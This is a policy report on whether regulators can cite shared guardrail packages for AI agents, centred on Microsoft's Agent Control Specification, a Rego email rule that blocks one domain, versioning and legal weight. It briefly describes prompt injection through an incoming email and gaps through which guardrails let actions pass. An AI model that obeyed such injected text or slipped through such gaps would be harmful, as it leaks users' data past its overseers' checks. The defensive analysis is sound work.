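# Shared guardrail packages for AI agents as a route for safety regulation

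## What guardrail packages are and how a regulator can cite them

A guardrail package is a set of ready-made checks on the behaviour of AI agents, which a company or an open-source community publishes in numbered versions for other developers to install. An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as sending email or paying refunds. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can allow, block, change or escalate what the agent reads, says or does. Microsoft, which publishes one of the larger packages, reported in 2026 that its customers had been assembling such checks by hand, with each team keeping its own version in its own code.

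A law may require a firm to keep its agents from leaking customer data but let the firm choose the method (an outcome duty). A guardrail package is one such method. A regulator could recommend the package, accept its use as evidence of compliance, or make it compulsory. If the package has no legal weight, its maintainer (the person or organisation that can change it and publish new versions) may rewrite a rule, and users can choose whether to adopt the new version. Once a legal text refers to the package, the maintainer's edits start to affect who has complied with the law. How much they do so depends on the wording of the reference and on what the package contains.

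### The agent's loop and the places for a check

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) defines an agent as a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next. The model receives a request, along with any documents and history the developer's software has assembled. It answers with text or with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. The surrounding program, known as the host, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

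Some of the text that passes through this loop comes from strangers. An incoming email can contain an instruction to forward the last ten invoices, and the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The developer can add a line to the prompt forbidding the agent to forward invoices, but this is a weak defence because, as Microsoft points out, the model receives that line in the same stream as the attacker's text. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt changes how likely the agent is to take an action but can't stop an unwanted action once the model proposes it. This is why a guardrail is meant to sit outside the model.

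The Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format that Microsoft announced on 2 June 2026, lets a host run checks at eight points: at the start of the session, when the user's input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each call to a tool, at the final output, and at the end of the session. For a regulator, the point before a tool call probably matters most, because the model has specified an action and its arguments but the tool hasn't yet carried it out. A check after the call can remove a secret from the tool's output, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

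Shaw lists four common places to run the checking code. Developers can wrap each tool inside the agent's own process, put a gateway in front of a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools), place a proxy on the agent's network path, or use a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The information available to the check depends on where it runs. The wrapper has every argument but no network destination, while the proxy has the destination and the body of the request but no description of the tool.

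Shaw ran one policy through the wrapper, gateway, proxy and hook on a single system, Oathpost, which Shaw also built. In each run, the decisions of the gateway, proxy and hook matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons, which covered only the test cases each could carry. The same tests also revealed a defect. The policy capped a search tool at 100 results, so a request for 10<sup>30</sup> results should fail everywhere. The wrapper, gateway and proxy sent the request to the policy, which denied it and recorded the denial. The hook could not convert so large an integer into the format it needed, and never consulted the policy. Depending on a setting, it then either refused the call without recording a decision or did nothing to stop it. This is one bug in one system, but it shows why a firm's statement that it "runs" a package is incomplete unless the firm also says where it runs.

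*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also distinguishes between voluntary and enforced compliance. In a voluntary set-up, the agent chooses whether to consult the policy engine before it acts. In an enforced one, the engine sits between the agent and its tools, so every action has to pass through it. Two firms can install the same version of the same package, with compliance voluntary at one and enforced at the other.

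### Rules, guard models and written policies

A policy engine is software that applies written rules to a proposed action and always gives the same answer for the same input. Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA), which uses a rule language called Rego, are the two that appear repeatedly in agent packages. Such rules suit structured data, such as the caller's role, the tool, the amount, the destination or the number of calls in the last minute. They are of little use for deciding whether an email is threatening or a paragraph amounts to medical advice.

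For questions like those, developers use a guard model, a trained classifier or language model that judges whether content or an action breaks a policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the traditional kind is a classifier trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier infers the boundary from those examples without being given the policy itself, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. A regulator who cited such a classifier would in effect be citing a file of numerical weights, which contains no written rules for a lawyer to read.

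OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model with a different design, takes a policy in ordinary prose along with the content to classify, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A developer can therefore revise the policy by editing the text. This is attractive for law because officials could read the same policy that the model applies. But the policy's effect depends on how a model interprets it, and different models may interpret the same sentence differently. OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model needs a lot of time and computing power.

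Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tried something similar on two company applications, one for human resources and one for security operations. Their system extracted rules from design documents, turned them into prompts, and had a language model classify inputs and outputs as permitted or forbidden. On 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, the best model they tried for classification, GPT-4o, was right between 68% and 73% of the time. The system did worse at extracting rules. Measured against policies written by security engineers, the best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the requirements for the human resources application and 19% for the security operations one. Both models are now old and current ones would likely do better, but the figures give some idea of how much can be lost in turning a policy document into a working check.

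Many packages mix these techniques. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from November 2026, describes the managed engine in Foundry, the company's hosted service for building agents, as a combination of deterministic rules, classifiers and judgments by language models. ACS allows the same combination, since a host can run a classifier first and pass its output to the policy engine as one more field. Microsoft's documentation page, *Agent Control Specification*, calls the result deterministic, meaning that the same manifest, data and mode give the same verdict if the outputs from outside components are also the same. If one of those components is a language model, the same email sent twice can still get two different verdicts.

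### The email rule

Microsoft's announcement of ACS uses the example of an email agent that must not send messages to external recipients, and Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* supplies working code for it. The rule consists of two files. One is the manifest, a configuration file that tells ACS which check to run and when. It states the version of the specification (0.3.1-beta), names a policy and the folder that holds it, and attaches that policy to the moment before a tool call. (The tutorial attaches it to the moment after the call as well.) It also tells ACS where in the host's data to look for the tool's name and arguments, and lists the agent's one tool, `send_email`. The other file is the policy, in Rego. Reduced to its logic, the part about recipients comes to this:

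> Deny if the moment is before a tool call, and the tool is `send_email`, and the recipient's address ends in "@example.net". Otherwise allow.

Suppose the model proposes an email to partner@example.net. The host pauses the call and gives ACS a snapshot of the situation. ACS extracts the tool's name and arguments and passes them to OPA, which tests the three conditions. All three are met, so ACS returns the verdict "deny" with the reason code `external_recipient_blocked`, and the host never runs the email function. If the address had been customer@example.com, which the tutorial treats as internal, the third condition would have failed and the email would have gone out.

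ACS has three other verdicts. With "warn", the host may proceed but records a warning; with "escalate", it must seek approval and block the action if no approver is available; with "transform", it must use an altered version of the content. In the tutorial, "transform" replaces the body of any email containing a tracking token with a redacted version before the tool runs. ACS only returns verdicts and relies on the host to enforce them, so a badly built host can run an action despite a "deny".

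The code blocks fewer addresses than its description covers. It blocks one domain and allows all others, including example.org and webmail providers, which are external on an ordinary reading. This is acceptable in a twenty-minute lesson, and a production version would presumably allow only the firm's own domains. But if a regulator cited the rule by its description and a firm installed the code, they would have different rules in mind. This report refers to the two files together, including the mismatch between them, as the email rule.

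ACS is also "fail closed", meaning that it blocks the action if the check itself breaks. In the tutorial, the reader points the manifest at a field that does not exist. ACS cannot find the tool's name, so it returns "deny" with a reason code reserved for runtime errors. A malformed manifest or a crash in the policy engine has the same effect. A "fail open" check instead lets the action proceed when no decision is available, typically with an alert. This is the default in Shaw's Oathpost. A firm might well prefer it, because under a fail-closed check one bad configuration file can stop every email the agent sends.

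"Fail closed" applies only when something fails. It doesn't apply when the agent writes to an address at example.org, because the email rule runs as written, finds no match, and returns its default verdict, which is "allow".

### What developers could install in 2026

ACS is part of the larger Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released in April 2026 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages. Agent OS is the policy engine. Agent Mesh handles agents' identities and the messages between them, Agent Runtime manages their privilege levels and provides a kill switch, and Agent SRE handles their reliability. Agent Compliance gathers evidence and grades it against legal and industry frameworks, Agent Marketplace signs and verifies plug-ins, and Agent Lightning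 governs training by reinforcement learning. Much of this goes well beyond guardrails, and a regulator who cited only "the toolkit" would include all of it. Microsoft wrote at the launch that agent governance was "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and that it hoped to move the project to a foundation.

Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* is a catalogue of 65 separate checks, which the company calls validators. Some are trivial, such as one that passes when the text is exactly two words long and another that passes when it is all in capitals. Others use trained models to detect personal data or attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and a few use a language model to grade the output. One detects negative statements about a single company, Sky Electric. A regulator could not sensibly cite the whole hub and would have to choose individual validators. It would also have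 to specify their settings, since many do nothing useful until a developer supplies a list or a threshold.

Commercial vendors also sell packages tied to specific laws. Aguardic offers "policy packs" for the EU AI Act, the US health-privacy law HIPAA and several industry frameworks, from $499 a month, and advertises that subscribed packs update automatically when regulations change. Its EU AI Act pack contains four rules. Aguardic states on the same page that it is not a law firm and does not provide legal advice, so subscribers rely on its reading of each new law without a legal opinion to support it.

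Some proposals would have communities write the rules together. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) outlines a process in which working groups of domain experts collect requirements, turn them into machine-readable templates, test and review the templates openly, release them, and then maintain or retire them. The templates govern access to shared datasets and models, for instance by requiring signatures from a dataset's owners before a download. They do not cover an agent's actions, such as how it uses its email account. The same process would carry over fairly easily to guardrail packages, and it includes archiving outdated rules, a step that most packages' launch posts leave out.

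### Versions, registries and pins

Developers mostly get these packages from a registry, a public service that stores software for download, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or NuGet for Microsoft's .NET. Each release has a version number. If a project's configuration gives only a package's name, the installer will usually fetch the newest compatible release. A version pin tells the installer to use one exact version. Pinning keeps out unexpected changes, including tampered releases like the one in the attack on the guardrails-ai package, but it also keeps out fixes until somebody changes the pin.

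People do not always pin a version. Microsoft published an example configuration for the toolkit's own validation tools that points to the project's main branch, which developers edit from day to day. A comment beside it recommends pinning to a release, but anyone who copies the line and overlooks the comment gets whatever the maintainers last merged.

A package's address can also change. Until 2026, Guardrails AI distributed its validators through a private registry that required an account key. With version 0.11.0, it moved them to the public registry PyPI under new import names, and set 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff for the old registry and the servers that ran some validators' models. After that date, a legal text that identified a validator by its old address would cite an address that no longer worked, even though the validator still existed.

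Even when a developer pins an exact version of a package, its rules can change, for three reasons seen in ACS and related packages. First, a manifest can inherit rules from a parent file at a web address, and whoever controls that address can edit the parent without changing the package's version number. Second, packages can contain other packages. NVIDIA has built Guardrails AI's validators into its own package, NeMo Guardrails, so a developer who pins NeMo Guardrails also needs to check that the validators stay the same. Third, the version number may not be the rule's own. The "0.3.1-beta" in the email rule's manifest is the version of the format. The Rego file that determines who counts as external has no version number, so a firm could rewrite it every day and truthfully report that it was on 0.3.1-beta throughout.

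That label is also ambiguous because two documents that give the version as 0.3.1-beta describe different designs. Microsoft's announcement describes ACS with four verdicts and treats redaction as a separate "effect" that can accompany them. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the description published with the code in the Rust package registry, lists the toolkit's departures from that original. The main one is that it replaces effects with a fifth verdict, "transform". Some inconsistency is to be expected because the specification is still in public preview and Microsoft warns that details may change before general release, but it would matter much more in a statute.

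### Five degrees of legal weight

Package makers already connect their products to the law. Microsoft's *Compliance*, an index page for the toolkit, links to documents that match its features to the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, Singapore's governance framework for AI, South Korea's AI framework act and several industry standards. The index describes these documents as internal self-assessments, not third-party certifications. In each, Microsoft asserts that its features help to meet a requirement, but the index does not list any regulator that cites the toolkit. The guide to the AI Act for agent builders by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body that promotes open standards for agents, does not list a citation by a regulator either. The foundation tells readers that following an open specification does not automatically prove legal compliance.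 Neither document set out to catalogue citations by regulators, so the lack of any in them is weak evidence that none exists.

To see what a citation would do, suppose a data-protection authority worries about agents that email client records to outsiders and has come across the email rule.

The authority's lightest option would be to suggest in guidance that firms check recipients before an agent's email tool runs, giving Microsoft's rule as an example. A firm could lawfully do something else, and following the suggestion would not by itself give it legal protection. The effect would be more commercial than legal, as customers and insurers began to ask for the rule the authority had named.

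The package carries a little more weight if a court or regulator treats use of the rule as evidence of reasonable care. After a leak, the firm can show in its favour that it had installed the email rule and that the rule was running that day. The other side can answer that the leaked email went to an address at example.org, which the rule would not have stopped, and that a careful firm would have read the code. The court or regulator weighs the two arguments itself, since the law does not set how much the package should count.

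Safe harbours and presumptions of conformity both specify what legal protection a firm gets for following a cited practice. A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects a firm from some liability if it follows a named practice. If the email rule were that practice, the firm in the last example could defend itself by proving that it ran the rule, and the claimant's argument about example.org might fail. Under the EU's version, a presumption of conformity, a product that meets a cited standard is taken to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The argument about example.org would still be open, but the authority would have to make it.

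The relevant presumption for AI is in *Article 40* of the EU AI Act. It applies only to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that conform to "harmonised standards", or parts of them, whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. It covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so conforming to a cybersecurity standard would not create a presumption that a firm meets the human oversight requirements. Publication is a long process. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the European Commission's formal request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the AI standards. The drafts available for the paper in January 2026 were still working documents. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission examines the substance of each finished standard and submits it for publication only if it accurately reflects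 the Act's provisions.

The email rule cannot take that route by itself, because it is a company's code and not a standard from a recognised standards body. But a harmonised standard might require a high-risk system to block messages to recipients its operator has not approved, and a firm might use a repaired version of the email rule to do so. The presumption would then attach to meeting the standard, and the firm would still have to show that the package, as configured, met it. Many email agents would have no use for the presumption anyway. The AAIF's guide explains that the Act classifies an agent by its job, so one that summarises internal documents may be subject to few duties, while one that screens job applicants may count as high risk. The EU has postponed the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

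Incorporation by reference removes the firm's choice by making an outside document binding when a law or rule names it, without reprinting the text. A static reference names one fixed version. For example, the authority might require any agent with access to client records to apply the email rule as Microsoft published it on a given date. A firm that ran no such check would be in breach even if no client record had ever leaked. On a strict reading, so would a firm that had replaced the list of one blocked domain with a better list of permitted ones. The gap at example.org would stay in the law until the authority amended its own text.

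A dynamic reference names the latest version of a document, whatever that is at the time. It would fix that problem at once, because every firm under the rule would have to block example.org from the day Microsoft corrected the Rego file. But firms would also have to follow a correction that was mistaken, or one that suited Microsoft's customers better than the people whose records are at stake. Anyone with the power to merge changes into the software repository could therefore change what the law requires of those firms. US federal agencies may not incorporate documents by dynamic reference.

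## The case for citing shared packages

US regulators already give legal force to thousands of documents that private organisations wrote. Bremer's *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law* reports that, as of January 2018, federal regulations incorporated private standards by reference more than 17,000 times. One such standard is the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers has been developing since 1914. It covers equipment from household water heaters to nuclear reactors and is part of the law of all 50 states.

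Supporters of citing guardrail packages in regulation can present it as a new use of an old practice. On this view, a data-protection authority worried about agents emailing client records to strangers should pick a good recipient check that engineers outside government have already written, get its faults fixed and cite it, rather than write its own. Microsoft and the AAIF both argue for shared controls, but neither asks outright for regulators to cite them. The case for giving those controls legal weight comes mostly from the older American policy on technical standards.

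### Why US agencies prefer private standards

Federal policy began to favour private standards in the 1970s, and Congress made this preference law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA). Under the Act, federal agencies must use technical standards that "voluntary consensus standards bodies" have developed or adopted, unless doing so would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". An agency that uses a government-only standard instead must report its reasons. ASTM International, one of the larger standards bodies, says government should be "a partner in standards development, not a competitor".

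The president's Office of Management and Budget instructs agencies on how to apply the Act in Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016). The circular defines a voluntary consensus standards body as one whose procedures provide for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. Agencies have no duty to prefer a document from any other kind of body, even if it is excellent.

In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, reviewed incorporation by reference. Bremer, who did the research and describes it in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, interviewed officials at a dozen agencies and staff at the main standards bodies, including two that write standards for the web and for software. The review found two large problems. People sometimes had to pay a private body to read the law, and references went out of date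 as the standards changed. Bremer argued against remedies such as abolishing copyright in cited standards, because they would damage a valuable partnership between agencies and standards bodies, and preferred that agencies negotiate free read-only access with the publishers. The Conference based its Recommendation 2011-5 on this research, and OMB later built its own advice on access around the recommendation. The episode is encouraging for supporters of citation because the reviewers examined the practice closely and chose to repair it. An open-source package would also avoid the payment problem, because anyone can read it for free.

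### Expertise and cost

Bremer counts access to technical expertise outside government among the main benefits of the policy. With agents, the gap in knowledge between government and outside experts may be large. In Shaw's tests, a hook never checked the policy when a request asked for 10<sup>30</sup> results. People who build such systems know to look for faults like this, and a data-protection authority probably employs few of them. Bremer adds that by the time an agency needs a technical standard, one often already prevails in the industry, and the agency may have to use it to do its job.

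The expertise argument supports some parts of a package better than others. Microsoft's engineers know more than most authorities about where a host can intercept a tool call, but they have no such advantage in deciding who counts as an outsider to a client's file. Bremer draws a similar line between technical standards, which concern things like a product's size, strength or performance, and overall regulatory goals, which the agency should set itself. OMB likewise expects agencies to scrutinise a standard less closely when it mainly specifies terms, measurements or test methods. An authority could therefore adopt ACS's interception points and verdicts fairly comfortably, but should hesitate to adopt a vendor's list of blocked domains. Within those limits, the argument needs little new evidence, since most people who build agents plainly work outside government.

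Citing shared packages could save money for both the government and firms. OMB's first stated goal for the policy is to spare the government the expense of developing its own standards and to reduce the burden of complying with its rules. Firms could save more than the government. If 1,000 firms each build agents in three frameworks, and every framework needs its own version of the recipient check, those firms write it 3,000 times. With a portable rule, somebody writes the logic once and each firm supplies a list of permitted domains.

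The lists still matter, though. The email rule's logic works as written, but the rule fails at example.org because of the domain it names. Each firm would also have to connect the package to its own systems, test it there and keep it up to date. If the package is a commercial product, firms would have to pay for a subscription, such as Aguardic's at $499 a month, and OMB tells agencies to consider whether small and medium-sized firms can comply with a standard before the agencies use it. Microsoft reported in its ACS announcement that customers were duplicating work, but it gave no figure for the saving. It is still unknown whether a cited package would cost firms less than their own checks once these expenses are included.

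### Direct testing and shared scrutiny

A regulator that publishes a rule in prose learns how the rule works in practice by inspecting firms or waiting for complaints. If the rule is executable, officials can test it before they cite it. For the email rule, an official would prepare a snapshot in which the agent proposes to email someone at example.org, record "deny" as the expected verdict, and run the policy on the snapshot. The policy would return "allow". The official would find the gap within seconds, without visiting a firm and before any client's records leaked. After Microsoft corrected the rule, the official could rerun the same case to check the correction, and the regulator could keep the case in a test suite for every later version.

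Package makers already work this way. Microsoft maintains a set of fixed test inputs to check that the .NET and Rust versions of ACS return the same verdicts for the same snapshots, and it treats any departure from the specification as a bug. The method is most reliable for a policy engine. With a guard model, officials would have to run each case many times and accept an error rate.

This argument is good, but it supports a common format more than common rules. ACS converts the details of a proposed action into one standard input, whatever framework the agent uses. An authority could therefore run its example.org case against any firm's own rule that accepted that input, without needing every firm to run Microsoft's. It is also not yet known how well the test results would predict the package's behaviour once firms have configured it, wherever they have installed it, against people who are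 trying to get past it.

Faults in a shared package should be easier to find because more people examine it. This argument is familiar from open-source software, where the programmer Eric Raymond put it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If a logistics company using the email rule noticed a message going out to example.org, it could file a public report, Microsoft could correct the policy, and every other user could install the correction. If each firm had a private rule with the same gap, each might have to discover it through its own leak. A regulator could speed up corrections by reporting the faults it found during inspections.

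However, people can use software without inspecting it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, went unnoticed in public releases for about two years, although a large share of websites depended on the library. An official citation might reduce scrutiny if firms assumed that the regulator had already checked the rules. The argument depends on how many users read a package's rules, how quickly its maintainers respond to reports, and how soon firms install corrections. Researchers could measure all three from public repositories and download records, and an authority would want those figures for the particular package before relying on the argument. It would also have to weigh any gain against the harm that a single fault could cause when thousands of firms share it.

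### A vendor's repository against the federal definition

Microsoft's repository for the Agent Governance Toolkit is a useful test case for whether a package could count as a voluntary consensus standard. ACS might well qualify as a "standard", since OMB's definition includes rules for the "common and repeated use" of products and processes. It is harder to show that the process behind it meets the requirements for voluntary consensus.

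The repository does best on openness. OMB wants interested parties to have meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination, under transparent procedures. Microsoft develops the toolkit in public, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and invites bug reports, proposals for changes and code that connects ACS to other frameworks. Taking part is free, whereas OMB warns that the fees of some standards bodies can keep out small firms and public interest groups. But a patients' association that wants a stricter rule on medical records can read the repository and may still have nobody who can write the rule in Rego. Being invited to make proposals also doesn't give outsiders a say in whether those proposals are adopted.

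The balance criterion is much harder to meet. OMB wants many kinds of participant to have a real part in the work and none to control the outcome. Microsoft publishes the specification, signs the toolkit's releases and sells services for building agents. Other vendors support ACS, including the agent framework company CrewAI, which endorsed it at its launch, but they only add more firms of the kind that a regulator might want to restrain.

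An antitrust case shows that even an industry association can struggle to establish that it meets the circular's definition of a standards organisation. The security-testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO, an association that sets standards for testing anti-malware products (Contreras, 2019). AMTSO, through Symantec, one of its principal members, asked the court to dismiss the claim that its conduct was automatically unlawful. It cited a 2004 statute that protects standards organisations from such claims and defines them by the same five attributes as the circular. In June 2019 the US Justice Department intervened to oppose dismissal, arguing that whether AMTSO qualified was a question of fact. The case is not a direct precedent, because it concerned antitrust liability and not citation in a regulation. But it suggests that a court may look at how a body is run, and a repository controlled by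 one company starts from a weaker position than an association with many members.

Public repositories meet some of OMB's due process criteria better than others. The criteria include public written procedures, adequate notice, enough time to review drafts, access to other people's objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts. Public repositories are good for keeping objections visible to everyone, often with the exact line of code in dispute. They provide notice less reliably, because a maintainer of an ordinary open-source project can propose a change and merge it the same day, and the MIT licence doesn't prevent this.

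The circular also requires an impartial route for procedural appeals, and Microsoft's announcement doesn't describe one. Dissatisfied users of an open-source package can "fork" it, which means copying the code and maintaining a separate version. That is a real protection when the package has no legal weight. But once a regulator has cited Microsoft's version, a firm that switches to a fork loses whatever protection the citation gave it.

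Finally, consensus means general agreement after fair consideration of comments and objections. Microsoft's announcement doesn't indicate that changes to ACS need agreement from anyone outside the company. Microsoft could adopt a procedure that requires such agreement. It also hopes to move the toolkit to a foundation, which might lead to such a procedure, depending on who could vote there. The NTTAA also covers standards that a consensus body has "adopted", so a body with the right procedures could adopt a finished specification it didn't write.

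Until something like that happens, the statutory preference would not apply to the toolkit, but agencies could still use it. OMB allows agencies to use other suitable standards when no suitable consensus standard exists. When one exists but is impractical, OMB tells them to consider alternatives that meet their needs, work well technically and economically, and are already widely used. It justifies this flexibility partly by citing emerging technologies. Agencies have also given legal force to a single company's text. Bremer notes that when the Federal Aviation Administration orders a repair to a type of aircraft, it incorporates by reference the service information from the manufacturer's manual. The comparison is limited, because the manual concerns that manufacturer's aircraft and a defect the agency has already identified, whereas a guardrail package would govern agents that other companies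 built.

In the circular, OMB also tells agencies to prefer performance standards, which state a required result and leave the method open. This counts against the stronger forms of citation, because a Rego file that names the tool, the field and the domain leaves very little open. OMB also recommends that agencies consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative means of compliance. An agency that followed both pieces of advice might list the email rule, once repaired, as one acceptable method without making it compulsory.

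### Portable controls for agents

Microsoft's case for ACS rests more on engineering than on law. Traditional access control determines whether a credential may use a resource. In Microsoft's example, a credential for the messaging service Slack is harmless while an agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Telling these situations apart requires the history of the session, which existing tools supply in different ways or not at all. With ACS, the host passes that history to the policy in a standard form. The same manifest can then be used when an agent moves from a Python service to one written for Node, another programming environment, and a security team can write, version and audit its rules in one place.

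That would also help regulators, who could compare firms without learning every framework. But much would then depend on a format whose current design Microsoft controls.

The AAIF argues more broadly for open standards of this kind. A shared record format preserves evidence when a company changes vendors, and a shared way of identifying agents lets a tool determine which agent is making a request and which organisation is responsible for it. In the foundation's example, an agent issues a refund in a few seconds, but months later the company may have to show which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

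The foundation claims only that open specifications can reduce duplicate work and "give auditors a consistent record to examine", and it warns against treating a specification as proof of compliance. A regulator who fully accepted this argument would have grounds to recommend a package or to treat its records as evidence. To grant a safe harbour, the regulator would also need a reason to believe that firms running the package cause less harm.

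### Licensed private regulators

Under some proposals, the government would license an organisation to choose and maintain the checks, so the government would never have to cite a package itself. The best known is the "regulatory market" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

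For the email rule, the government might set a maximum rate at which agents leak client records. A licensed regulator could then require its clients to run a repaired version of the rule, and replace it the following week if a better one appeared, without waiting for the law to be amended. This keeps the benefits of outside expertise and makes somebody answerable for the choice of package. However, the government would have to measure leaks that firms have strong reasons to hide and stop firms from choosing the most lenient regulator, both of which are hard to do.

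California's legislature considered a related bill, SB 813, in 2025 but did not pass it that year. The bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries, close to a safe harbour. The quality of the private bodies' checks would therefore have affected what injured people could recover.

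### Where demand may come from

In the United States, the nearest source of demand is the voluntary White House accord on AI safety, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Legislation could follow later, but the administration currently prefers cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

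According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the signatories SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to deadlines. Each is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Checking each tool call before it runs is an obvious way to prevent some of this access.

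Six companies therefore have to set minimum standards for similar controls at the same time, and their auditors will need something to audit against. A shared package would meet both needs. But the White House's phrase is "minimum *internal* standards", so each company can write its own and need not publish them. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out. Microsoft, which publishes the toolkit, is not among the six. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. Supporters of shared packages can probably expect no more than that from it for now.

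In Europe the pressure comes from law, but the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed those rules but not the main transparency duties. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design agents that deal with the public so that people know they are talking to AI. A guardrail package helps little with that, but it would help more with the postponed duties. These include automatic logging throughout a high-risk system's life, and firms using such systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The AAIF advises companies to build these records and controls now, and to store the active policy version with each record of an agent's actions. A company that takes this advice may have to choose its controls before it knows which harmonised standards will carry a presumption of conformity.

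## The case for rules that anyone can read for free

Bremer's review of American practice treated the price of reading a cited standard as a problem that agencies could fix by negotiating free read-only access with the publisher. Some lawyers and campaigners take the stricter view that once a text has legal force, everyone must be able to read, copy and discuss it without paying or asking permission. Carl Malamud founded the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org, which posts standards that governments have written into law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has defended it in court. Much of the academic argument comes from two professors of administrative law, Peter Strauss of Columbia University and Nina Mendelson of the University of Michigan.

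On this view, a regulator could cite the email rule, which anyone can download, but could not give legal force to a commercial classifier that only subscribers can query.

### Readers beyond the regulated firm

The most familiar argument, about notice, is that a government should not punish a firm for breaking a rule that the firm could not read. Standards bodies can reasonably answer that a toy maker can usually afford the standard for toys and will treat it as a business expense. Critics reply that a firm can refuse to buy a voluntary standard that costs too much, but once a regulation cites the standard, the firm has to buy it and the publisher has no competitor.

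Mendelson's article *Private Control over Access to the Law* (2014) puts more weight on the people a rule is meant to protect. A family living near a gas pipeline has no business reason to buy the pipeline standard, but they need its text to judge how much protection the government has given them, notice violations, and ask for a stricter rule. When the public can't read an agency's rules, the agency also escapes some of the criticism that would otherwise keep it careful.

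Lisa Milice, a mother, took the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to court because she wanted to read ASTM's standard for infant bath seats without paying. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit dismissed her petition because she had filed it too late, so the court did not decide whether she had a right to read the standard for free.

The same argument applies to a client whose accountant uses an email agent. Suppose the data-protection authority has cited the email rule, and the accountant truthfully reassures the client that the firm runs "the approved check on external recipients". A client who could read the policy file would see that it blocks one domain and lets example.org through, and could complain to the authority before anything leaked. Few clients will read Rego, but Mendelson's argument holds as long as a few capable readers do, such as a journalist or a consumer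 group, and nobody can stop them from publishing what they find.

### From lost copyright to fair use in the United States

Some American court rulings hold that a text has no copyright once it is law, while others leave the copyright in place and excuse a particular person for copying.

The main ruling of the first kind is *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002). Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, bought a model building code on disk and posted it as the law of Anna and Savoy, two small towns that had adopted it. The code's publisher accused him of copyright infringement, but the full Fifth Circuit sided with Veeck, nine to six. The majority reasoned that nobody can own the law, and that once a town has enacted a code, only the code's exact words state the law accurately. The publisher kept its copyright in the document as a model code.

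The majority also limited its ruling to codes written for enactment and adopted whole, as distinct from standards written for other purposes that a law merely mentions. Developers write guardrail packages for other developers to run, so *Veeck* probably wouldn't cover a package that a regulation cited by name.

*Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2020, also denied copyright, but because of who had written the text. Georgia's official code came with annotations, such as summaries of court decisions, which a private publisher drafted under the supervision of an arm of the legislature. Malamud's organisation posted the whole code. The Court held, by five votes to four, that officials with the power to make law cannot be the "authors" of what they produce in that role, even when the material has no binding force. As the legal-technology site LawNext explains,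 this doesn't settle the position of private standards, because a body like ASTM is not a government actor. Microsoft isn't one either, so the ruling leaves the same question open for rules that Microsoft writes.

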